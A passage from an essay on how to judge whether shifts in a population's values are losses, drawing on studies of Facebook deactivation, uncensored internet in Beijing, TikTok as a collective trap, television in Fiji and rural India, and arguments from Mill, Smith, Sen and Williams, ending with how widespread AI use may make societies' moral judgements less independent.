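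Life satisfaction can also miss a change altogether, as it did when X's ranking moved people's political opinions.

### Who keeps the list

Whether the Facebook result is a gain or a loss depends on how an investigator weights the outcomes. Deactivation raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations and lowered news knowledge by 0.19. If she considers only these two outcomes, deactivation did net harm if she weights them equally, but net good if she gives well-being three times the weight. The measurements are equally accurate in both cases. If she takes her weights from a population whose values have drifted, they will reflect the values it holds now.

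A changed population may also change the indicators, without anyone intending harm. India's early national health surveys counted people as ill if they had been confined to bed for at least a day or couldn't carry on with their normal activities. Later surveys counted any departure from a state of physical or mental well-being, which people judge for themselves. Srinivasan and colleagues found no stated reason for the change, though they suspect that it brought India into line with the World Health Organization's definitions. The new definition includes illnesses that don't put people to bed, but it also allows the differences in expectation that worried Sen to affect the results. Those differences affected the old definition too, since a woman who can't afford to rest will carry on through a fever and be counted as healthy.

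One partial answer is to fix the indicators in advance, much as researchers preregister an experiment. A country about to let AI companions into most of its homes could write down now what it would regard as a bad sign, such as more suicides, less time spent with other people, or sixteen-year-olds who can't follow a two-page argument. It would also have to say how large a change would count, and have it measured by a body that can't quietly alter the questions. People in 2050 could still reject the list as foolish, but they would have to do so openly, with the results in front of them.

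A list of indicators fixed before the change judges it by the earlier generation's values. An English committee in 1900 might well have included illegitimate births, and its successors would have concluded from the rising figure that the country was in serious decline. The least arbitrary indicators are those that people on both sides of a change would accept as bad, which favours early death and illness over anything to do with marriage or religion. Where the two sides disagree, statisticians could continue the old series alongside the new one, which costs little and stops either generation from hiding the other's evidence.

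A list limited to indicators that both sides accept will leave out the changes they disagree about most. For example, critics of life insurance in the nineteenth century could not have used insurers' mortality tables to settle whether it was right to put a price on a life.

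## Beijing students given uncensored internet: judging after knowing both sides

When statistics can't settle whether a change of values was a loss, an investigator could ask people who have lived with both the old values and the new. Few such people remain once a whole society has changed together. In 2015 two economists tried to create such a group by giving students in Beijing free access to websites that the Chinese government blocks.

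### The experiment

China's internet filter, the Great Firewall, blocked Google, Facebook, YouTube and news sites such as the BBC and the New York Times. Cheap software could get around it, but only about 3% of the country's internet users regularly paid for such software. No law explicitly regulated the software when the experiment began.

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018, published in the American Economic Review in 2019), Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates from two universities. They set aside 331 who already used software to bypass internet censorship and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups.

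| | No encouragement | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|
| No free software | 185 | 328 |
| Free software for 18 months | 313 | 650 |

The software normally cost $25 a month. It also recorded which foreign websites the students visited, under an identity number instead of a name.

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from China's. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 for each correct answer in four quizzes, using the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition to find the answers. Some students got the encouragement without the software, so Chen and Yang could check whether the messages alone changed people's answers. They found changes on almost none of the measures.

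In April 2017, 1,372 of the original students completed the final survey. About a quarter had dropped out, at similar rates in every group.

### Few students went looking

Of the students who received only the software, 55% activated it. In the same prize draw, 100 students won a free account with a Chinese video service, and 86% of them activated it within a week. Students who regularly used the software spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but almost none of that time on foreign news.

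The students knew about the censorship, since fewer than 1% said at the start that they were unaware of it. Fear doesn't seem to have stopped them either, since most used the monitored software to look at pornography at least once, and $2.50 was enough to get many to open the New York Times. Chen and Yang think the students mainly underestimated how much they would learn. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang, who grew up in China, says that a generation raised on a blocked internet may feel little demand for foreign information.

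These students had free access to the uncensored internet and mostly ignored it, but their lack of interest was partly caused by the censorship. A person can't judge how much she would value something from a rough idea of what it is. An official therefore couldn't fairly cite the students as proof that censorship harmed nobody who minded it.

News of censored events also didn't spread much among students by itself. People who have never heard of an event don't know to ask about it. If a student had learned about a censored event from foreign news, her roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to know of it. Chen and Yang estimated that if every student received the software, the share who knew that foreign leaders appeared in the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore wealth, would rise by only three percentage points. If every student also received the encouragement, the share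 would reach 98%.

### What changed after the payments

The newsletters had no visible effect on reading, but the quizzes increased it. During the quiz months, encouraged students who had activated the software spent 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times. The payments stopped in March 2016, and over the following year encouraged students still read it for 3.4 minutes a week more than students who had received only the software. That difference is about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes that the newspaper's American subscribers averaged. The students' reading also followed events, more than doubling in the week of the Panama Papers and again when Donald Trump spoke by phone with the president of Taiwan.

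The amount that encouraged students would pay for uncensored access rose by about a third, or $1.05 a month. When the free subscription ran out, Chen and Yang offered to renew it for $4.50 a month, and 23% of the encouraged students paid. Fewer than 1% of students who had never had the software bought it. Including those who said they would buy another tool, 52% of the encouraged students meant to keep their access, compared with about 21% of those who had received only the software. Students who received only the software had read almost no foreign news, so part of the demand in both groups was probably for Google, social media and entertainment.

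The encouraged students' politics changed too. On scales from 0 to 10, their trust in the central government fell by about 1.6 points, and their ratings of its economic and political performance fell by about 1.3 points each. They were more likely to say that China's institutions needed fundamental change. The share who planned to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points, from 21%. However, they were no more likely to take part in protests.

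Most of this could come from applying old standards to new facts. The closest thing to a change of values is that the encouraged students considered living in a democracy more important.

Out of seven questions on recent censored events, the students given uncensored internet answered almost one more correctly than other students did. But not all their opinions became more accurate. They raised their forecasts of American economic growth, which were already too high, and became slightly too gloomy about the Chinese stock market. Chen and Yang found that their views had moved closer to those of students who had used software to get around censorship all along, but warn that this doesn't necessarily make the views more accurate.

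### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed deciding which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know and can enjoy both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more valuable pleasure. Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and said that a fool who disagrees knows only his own side of the question.

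By this standard, we can disregard the students' early indifference to foreign news, because they had hardly read any. Their later preference should count, though it falls short of Mill's "almost all", since only about half of the encouraged students meant to keep their access. That figure understates support among students who knew both sides, because about a third of the group never activated the software. It also depends on what students would pay for, and some who preferred the open internet may have wanted to spend the money on other things.

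A more serious difficulty is that learning about the second option may change the person judging, as becoming a parent does. A religious convert has lived with and without the faith, and a heavy smoker has lived with and without cigarettes. Each may prefer where they ended up, but we can't tell from Mill's test whether they discovered something good or merely came to want it.

Mill did consider people who move in the direction he disliked, such as those who love poetry when young and later sink into idleness. He replied that they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasure before they settled for the lower, so they no longer counted as judges. This may well be true of some. But a cult leader can say the same about members who leave, and if we disqualify everyone who abandons the favoured side, the test can only come out in that side's favour.

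Chen and Yang favor learning as the explanation for the Beijing results. After reading foreign outlets, students gave a higher estimate of how much these added to domestic news, and so they paid for access. Chen and Yang compare this with Pascaline Dupas's study of Kenyan villagers, in which a one-off subsidy for mosquito nets made villagers willing to pay more for nets a year later, mostly because they had learned how useful the nets were. Presumably nobody's values had changed. But Chen and Yang accept that their experiment can't separate learning from habit, and that students might have come to overrate foreign news. Unlike a mosquito net, a newspaper also suggests what its readers should care about.

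### Moving people both ways

One fix is to move some people from A to B and others from B to A, then ask each group which it prefers.

| People who moved from A to B prefer | People who moved from B to A prefer | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | Evidence that B is better |
| A | A | Evidence that A is better |
| B | A | Self-endorsement: each group likes where it ended up |
| A | B | Attachment: each group misses where it began |

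A little algebra separates the two influences. Let b be how much better B really suits people, and let s be the extra liking that people acquire for wherever they now live. Then:

preference for B among those who moved to B = b + s

preference for B among those who moved to A = b − s

b is the average of the two groups' preferences for B. If the first group prefers B by 5 points and the second still prefers it by 1, then b is 3 and s is 2. If the first group prefers B by 5 and the second prefers A by 5, then b is 0, and all the approval in both groups comes from having settled in.

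This works only if s is the same in both directions, and often it won't be. People get more attached to smoking than to not smoking. They may also keep part of B when they leave it, as X users did when they switched off the ranked feed but kept the accounts they had found through it. If B changes people permanently, everyone in the comparison has been changed, and both groups might prefer B for that reason alone. Asking people what they approve of, instead of what they crave, may help with cigarettes, but not with a way of life that changes what people approve of.

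So if we suspect that B wins people over, a verdict against it is stronger evidence than a verdict in its favour. In the earlier example, where people approved of good changes 95% of the time and bad ones 60% of the time, approval raised an investigator's confidence that the change was good only from 50% to about 61%. But disapproval is eight times as likely after a bad change as after a good one (40% against 5%), so it would raise her confidence that the change was bad from 50% to about 89%.

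The Beijing experiment only moved people from a censored internet to an open one. It did not include people who grew up with an open internet and then lived behind the filter, such as foreign students who spent 18 months in Beijing without any way around it. If those students still wanted foreign news, we could be more confident that the Beijing students had learned something, but if they had lost interest by the second year, both groups would simply have adapted to the internet they had.

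Access to foreign media doesn't always turn people against what they are used to. Chen and Yang cite research by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, who found that watching West German television made East Germans more supportive of their own government.

### After a month without Facebook

Allcott and colleagues found a similar result to the Beijing experiment's when they paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. After the payments ended, the people who had been away still used Facebook much less than those who had stayed, and they put a lower monetary value on it. They seem to have underestimated life without Facebook, much as the students had underestimated foreign news.

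Taken alone, this could be another case of people liking the situation they ended up in. Someone who has spent a month away from Facebook has new evening habits and may just be used to them. To complete the comparison, researchers would have to pay people who don't use Facebook to join for a month, then see how many stayed and how much they would pay to stay.

Still, the result deserves more weight than a convert's enthusiasm. Most participants had presumably used Facebook for years, so it had far more time to shape their tastes than the four-week break did. They could also go back freely, and habit, friends and notifications all made that easy.

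### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

People may disapprove of a platform they use every day and still not leave it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked each student how much she would need to be paid to deactivate her TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. The researchers would later make some offers at random and honour a deal only if the student's answers implied that she would accept it, so she had good reason to answer truthfully.

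The researchers asked the question in three versions. In the first, everyone else would stay on the platform. In the second, the researchers would also ask the other participants at her university to leave in return for payment. In the third, all the participants there, including her, would leave together. The table gives the average answers from each platform's users.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
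| She leaves and the others stay | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| She leaves and some of the others probably do too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row is the usual measure of a product's worth to its users, and it suggests that TikTok does them a lot of good. The last row suggests the reverse. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone leave.

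Both answers can be honest, because they compare TikTok with different things. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the average user is at −$24 when she and everyone else are on it. She would need to be paid $55 to leave alone, so being the only one without it must put her at −$79. She uses TikTok because −$24 is better than −$79, although she would prefer that nobody on campus had it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

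When the researchers asked users who wished the platforms didn't exist why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. People who didn't use the platforms disliked them too. According to *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, 83% of those who weren't on TikTok would pay for everyone to leave it.

The students might just have been expressing a general dislike of phones or technology companies, so the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. Users valued the existence of these apps, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them.

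These figures probably don't apply to all users. Only about half of the people who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually keen on a break. The answers also depend on the question. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, while 60% would pay for a shared month off, so some want a break from TikTok but don't want it abolished.

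The students weren't competent judges in Mill's sense either. Many of them had probably never known student life without these platforms, so they were guessing what it would be like, as the Beijing students had guessed about foreign news. They may have been too hopeful. A fair test would be to take whole campuses off TikTok for a year while others stayed on, then swap them and ask everyone which they preferred.

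Even so, the experiment counts against the idea that a population always approves of whatever has shaped it. These students had grown up with social media, which had surely influenced their friendships and tastes, but many of them still objected to it. Anyone who looked only at how much they used the platforms, or at how much each would need to be paid to give one up alone, would miss this objection.

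### Trying this with chatbots

Researchers could use the same design to study AI chatbots. In the ChatGPT trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues, every participant used the chatbot, so the trial couldn't show how regular users would feel after giving it up. Researchers could pay regular users to stop and non-users to start, then ask both groups whether they preferred life with or without the chatbot.

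It should also ask what they would want for everyone around them. A student might need a large payment to give up her chatbot while her classmates kept theirs, yet still prefer that nobody on her course had one.

AI companions would be harder to test, because giving one up doesn't restore what people had before. Someone who has talked mostly to a companion for two years may have lost touch with her friends. If researchers take the companion away for a month, she will compare having it with being alone, and will probably want it back. For a fair comparison, she would need enough time without it to find other company.

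## Television in Fiji and rural India: judging from another society

People who have lived with both the old values and the new have been through the change they are judging. People in another society may not have, so perhaps they can judge it more fairly. Television reached the Fijian province of Nadroga in 1995, and cable television spread through Indian villages in the following years. In both places viewers took up values from the screen. Most outside readers have called the change harmful in Fiji and beneficial in India.

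### Schoolgirls in Fiji

Fijians traditionally admired large, sturdy bodies. Hosts urged people to eat so that they would become fat, and a robust body showed that someone could work hard and had relatives who cared for her. Dieting was rare, and people worried about *macake*, an illness whose main sign is a loss of appetite.

Anne Becker, an anthropologist and psychiatrist at Harvard, and her colleagues surveyed 63 ethnic Fijian girls at two secondary schools within a month of television's arrival. In 1998 they surveyed 65 girls in the same grades.

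| | 1995 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying score on a questionnaire about eating | 12.7% | 29.2% |
| Had made themselves vomit to control their weight | 0% | 11.3% |
| Reported bingeing | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Had a television at home | 41.3% | 70.8% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the fall in bingeing. In the second survey, 74% of the girls said they felt too big or fat at least some of the time, and 69% had dieted.

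The evidence that television brought eating disorders to Fiji is weaker than Harvard Gazette (2009) suggested when it described girls who appeared free of Western eating disorders until "sexy soap operas and seductive commercials" arrived. One girl in eight already had a worrying score in 1995, and the 11.3% who had vomited were seven girls. The researchers questioned different girls in the two surveys, so they did not observe anyone changing, and they made no clinical diagnoses. Fiji was also changing in other ways. Paid work was replacing subsistence farming, health officials had begun to warn about obesity, and, as *The rise of eating disorders in Asia* points out, the country was starting to industrialise. Girls with a television at home had about 3.5 times the odds of a worrying score, but the link fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for the year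 of the survey. Even so, the review *Media and Cultural Influences in African-American Girls' Eating Disorder Risk* considers the Fiji research the closest anyone had come to showing that media cause disordered eating.

The girls' explanations make television's influence more plausible. In *Television, Disordered Eating, and Young Women in Fiji*, Becker (2004) analysed interviews with 30 of the girls from the second survey. They said little about attracting boys. Three wanted to lose weight to become flight attendants, and Becker thinks they may have been right that the airline preferred slim women. Others thought being thinner would make them less lazy and more useful at home.

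Many of them admired Xena, the heroine of a fantasy series who fights men and wins. One girl said her brothers often told her that boys were better than girls. Xena had given her an answer, she said, because now they knew that men and women were equal. The same girl said that Fijians had come to feel it was bad to have a huge body, and she had made herself vomit to lose weight.

Another girl thought television was bad because girls who copied it dieted until they fell ill. Becker notes that her concern partly reflects the old Fijian fear of losing one's appetite. So at least one critic of the change came from inside the society, and she apparently judged it by the earlier standards.

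Becker (2011), in *Social network media exposure and adolescent eating pathology in Fiji*, found that girls whose friends were more exposed to media had about 1.6 times the odds of being in the worst quarter for eating problems, whatever their own exposure. Comparing viewers with non-viewers in the same school would therefore miss the part of television's effect that spreads through friends.

### Women in rural India

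*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) had a stronger design. It used a survey that returned to the same households in 180 villages in three successive years, during which 21 of the villages got cable television for the first time. Jensen and Oster could therefore compare each woman's answers across years and check whether women changed more in those 21 villages than in villages where cable access had not changed. A nationwide shift in opinion could not produce such a difference.

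Women in the survey reported which of six situations, such as a wife cooking badly or neglecting the children, they thought justified a husband beating her. After cable arrived, the average number of situations they accepted fell by 0.16, equivalent to about one woman in six accepting one fewer. Women were also less likely to want their next child to be a boy and had more say in large household purchases.

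According to NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), the two economists suggest that viewers, without being urged to, copied ways of life that looked desirable. The Fijian girls described doing the same.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of the results from the original data but found several weaknesses. The published description of one of the six situations referred to a wife whose family had not given the expected money or jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who took household money and misused it or spent it on herself. Without that question, the fall shrinks from 0.16 to 0.11 and is only marginally significant. The share of women who rejected beating in all six situations did not change. Among women with no schooling, who made up more than half the sample, the fall was only about 0.06, compared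 with 0.32 among the rest. Because only 21 villages changed, chance could have strongly influenced the estimates.

The economist Berk Özler defended Jensen and Oster in the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?* He accused an earlier version of the replication of data mining, since anyone who analyzes a result in enough ways will eventually find one in which it disappears. He quoted Jensen and Oster's reply that only one of 18 ways of building the index made the effect statistically insignificant. Özler seems right that the index held up well, but the finding about women who reject all beating is still useful for understanding what kind of change this was. Women came to accept fewer excuses for beating, while the number who accepted none stayed the same. The difference by schooling also deserves some weight, since Jensen and Oster themselves noticed larger effects among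 educated women.

Another limitation is that the survey relied on women's reports of their own attitudes. Some women may have learned from television which answer sounds respectable, and none of the published outcomes measures whether husbands hit their wives less often.

### The same process, opposite verdicts

In both countries people saw attractive strangers on a screen and wanted to be more like them. In India, television also affected some women who didn't have one at home. The two changes would be hard to tell apart with a process test, so outsiders who condemn one and welcome the other must be judging the content of the changes.

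Outsiders sometimes side with a population's earlier values and sometimes with its later ones. One Fijian girl said that her mother wanted her to grow fat like herself. Most foreign readers would side with the mother, who held the earlier values, but in India they side with the women whose values had changed. These readers think that vomiting to lose weight is bad for girls and that accepting beatings is bad for wives, and they would think so whichever values came first.

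Judging by content also shows that television's effects should be judged separately. The girl who admired Xena learned from the same programmes that she was her brothers' equal and that her body was shameful. An outsider can welcome the first lesson and regret the second, which is more useful than giving a single verdict on the arrival of television.

### Smith's spectator and Sen's distant voices

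In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argues that we can assess our own motives only by stepping back from them and imagining how other people would see them. Someone who grew up alone could no more think about the beauty of his own character than about the beauty of his own face, because he would lack the mirror that society provides. We notice what other people approve of, and then learn to imagine what a fair and well-informed observer would think. Smith calls this observer the impartial spectator.

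The spectator can disagree with the neighbours. Smith distinguishes the wish for praise from the wish to deserve it, and thinks a wise person takes little pleasure in praise he knows he hasn't earned. In a population that has drifted together, people may all praise one another and still have reason to ask whether they deserve it.

Custom can also mislead a whole society. Smith's example is ancient Athens, where killing unwanted infants was so familiar that even the philosophers saw nothing wrong with it. Sen builds on this example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He uses the term "closed impartiality" for fair judgment among people who consult only one another, and argues that they may all share the same blind spot. Under open impartiality, they also consider how their practices look to people far away. Sen applies the point to the stoning of adulterous women under the Taliban, the abortion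 of female foetuses in parts of Asia, and the death penalty in China and the United States.

Sen's main target is the philosopher John Rawls, who asks what principles the members of a society would choose if they didn't know their own place in it. Sen objects that this leaves out people outside that society. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) replies that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for outside views. If so, Sen and Rawls disagree less about whether to consider outsiders' views than about how a theory of justice should include them.

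Sen also changes Smith's idea of the spectator. *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account* (Bréban and Gilardone, 2020) distinguishes Smith's impartial spectator, a "man within" whom the judge imagines, from Sen's, which is closer to the "man without", a real person whose opinion one can ask. The difference matters for value drift because an imagined observer may change along with the person who imagines him, while a real foreigner can say something that nobody at home would have thought of.

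Sen gives two reasons for listening to someone. The decision may affect her interests, which entitles her to a say, or she may have noticed something the people deciding have missed. Usually only the second reason applies to outsiders. They can offer an argument, and the people whose lives are in question have to examine it.

A visitor who tells a Fijian girl that thin women are ugly is only reporting her own taste. If the visitor says instead that repeated vomiting damages the teeth and can disturb the heart, she gives a reason that the girl can check and that ought to matter to someone who wants to be fit for farm work. The girl may also have reasons that the visitor should hear. If the visitor thinks the girl diets out of vanity, the girl may reply that she wants a job with an airline, and the visitor might then decide that the problem lies with the airline rather than the girl.

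If outside verdicts were binding, someone would also have to choose the outsiders. Committees from Stockholm and Riyadh would probably reach different conclusions about an Indian village, but each might raise a point the villagers had overlooked.

### How far outside the outsiders are

Smith knew that foreigners have blind spots too. He describes Europeans who were astonished that some North American peoples tied boards around their babies' heads to make them square. The Europeans forgot that for nearly a century their own women had squeezed their bodies into much the same shape, despite the deformities and illnesses this caused.

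*The impartiality of Smith's spectator* (2018) raises a related objection, that the spectator is a product of socialisation and will tend to spread conventional norms. Richardson (2021), in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, answers that people also learn from outsiders, so contact with them can correct a biased conscience. This seems right, though such contact works less well if the outsiders have been through the same changes.

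Most readers of the Indian study live in societies that have also become less tolerant of wife-beating. When they approve of the same change in Indian women's attitudes, they do so partly because the women have become more like them. Schwitzgebel's sceptic makes the same complaint about historians who measure progress by how closely the past resembles the present.

In Fiji, the girls also became more like Western girls, but Western readers were dismayed. Outsiders who dislike seeing their own habits spread are more credible than outsiders who like it, because familiarity would have inclined them to approve. Still, Western societies both promote thinness and treat eating disorders as illnesses, so the readers may simply have applied their own culture's medical view. Becker thinks it is too early to say whether the girls' behaviour matches Western diagnoses, though she notes that the physical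 risks are the same.

Approval from people in rich countries is therefore weaker evidence that the change in India was good. Better evidence comes from women like Vasanti, who hated being beaten even while she thought wives had to put up with it.

Outsiders' standards may also be those of the powerful. Fiji's first television programmes came mostly from the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and an American university led the research into their harmful effects. Iversen and Palmer-Jones similarly argue that measures of women's autonomy may reflect the ideals of educated people in rich Western countries. For example, a woman who decides alone about her healthcare might be independent, or she might have a husband who does nothing to help.

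That is a reason to hear from more outsiders. People rarely ask what Fijians think of American life, but Becker's account of their traditions suggests what some might say. Fijians expressed their identity by feeding and caring for others, and a thin body could be a sign that someone's relatives had neglected her. A Fijian visitor to an American city might be struck less by anyone's weight than by how many people ate alone. Americans could disagree, but Sen wants societies to hear this kind of observation.

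### When neither side could live the other's life

The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that such judgements always have a point. In "The Truth in Relativism" and later in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he distinguishes real from notional confrontations between two ways of life. A confrontation is real if people on one side could adopt the other side's way of life, and notional if they couldn't. To adopt it, they must be able to live that way in their own circumstances without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. Nobody today can become a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, because the societies that made those lives possible no longer exist. We can call a samurai's values wrong, but Williams thinks this matters little, since nobody has to choose between his life and ours.

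Williams's doubt doesn't rule out criticism of the changes in Fiji or India. The girls in Nadroga took up the new ideal, and some of them could presumably have given it up again. Williams himself thought that all confrontations between living cultures are now real.

Williams's argument has more force over long periods. If people in 2300 depend on AI systems for most of their company and their thinking, they may be unable to live as we do, and we can't live as they will. On his view, calling their lives a loss would then be rather like disapproving of the samurai. But the confrontation is still real for the generations in between, who could adopt either way of life, which is a reason to judge such a change early.

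Distance also seems unlikely to rule out all criticism. None of us could live as an ancient Athenian, yet the claim that it was bad to leave a healthy baby to die in ancient Athens seems to mean exactly what it would mean today. Williams partly allows for this. He thought that ideas of justice might apply to past societies in a way that other ethical ideas do not, because people then already argued about whether their arrangements were just.

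### The Amish as judges of their neighbours

Some communities live beside a change without fully joining it. The Old Order Amish are a Christian people of some 400,000, mostly in the United States. Each district decides which technologies to accept, often by asking whether a device would weaken the community. Around 1910, churches in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, barred telephones from members' homes, partly because they worried about gossip and about calls replacing visits. Later, many districts allowed a shared telephone in a shed, where people could call a doctor but were unlikely to talk for long.

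The Amish still have a society organised around visiting, and they trade with people who carry smartphones, so they can observe both ways of life at once. If an Amish farmer says that his non-Amish neighbours no longer drop in on one another, he is comparing them with people he knows, whereas the neighbours may have to rely on memory.

The Amish are less useful as judges of which life is better, because they choose as adults whether to be baptised into the church, and some of those who prefer another life leave. Suppose that of every 100 people raised Amish, 70 prefer the Amish life and 30 don't, and half of those 30 leave. In a survey of the remaining 85, 82% would say they prefer it, although only 70% of those raised Amish do. The real proportion who leave is probably about 15%, but nobody knows how many of those who stay would rather have left.

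The Amish also approve of their own values. Their children usually leave school at about fourteen and are taught early that the outside world is dangerous to their souls, and friends and family may shun anyone who leaves after baptism. Amish approval of the Amish way of life is therefore no better evidence than their neighbours' approval of theirs. People who have left the Amish, and the few outsiders who have joined, come closer to Mill's judges, though they chose which way to move.

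So it makes sense to ask the Amish what they notice about their neighbours, but to treat their overall verdict on them with more caution. The neighbours can likewise ask what an Amish girl who leaves school at fourteen will be able to do if she loses her faith at thirty.

### When most societies use the same AI systems

Distant voices are useful because they make different mistakes. If the same few AI systems help people everywhere to write, argue and decide what is fair, foreigners may come to share more of one another's blind spots. Statisticians have a simple formula for what this costs. If n judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then averaging their opinions is only as informative as consulting this many independent judges:

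effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If twenty societies' moral opinions are uncorrelated, the societies count as twenty judges. With a correlation of 0.1 they count as about seven, and with 0.5 as fewer than two, however many more societies are added. Nobody knows what the correlation is or how much AI is raising it, but even a modest correlation would make worldwide agreement much less impressive.

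For now, AI use is uneven. Microsoft estimated that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. It put the share of working-age people at about 25% in the richer countries of the global North, 14% in the South, and over 60% in the United Arab Emirates. People also use different systems. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was most popular in China and in countries such as Russia and Cuba, where American services are restricted or unavailable.

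Less-exposed societies therefore still exist, but unlike the Amish, most have not chosen to be less exposed. Many people have no reliable internet connection, or no AI system that works well in their language. They also differ from heavy users in income and schooling, which makes comparison harder, and they may start using AI as soon as they can afford it.

A chatbot can imitate a Fijian grandmother or an Amish bishop judging a new custom, but the imitation would come from the same system that everyone else was consulting. It would therefore be closer to Smith's man within than to Sen's man without. Its answer might still contain a good argument, which would be worth considering wherever it came from.

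AI is spreading at different speeds, so many places still have people who hardly use it. Researchers could ask them what they think of the lives of those who use it all day, and record the answers. Researchers could also follow the same people before and after AI arrives, as the Indian survey did with cable television.
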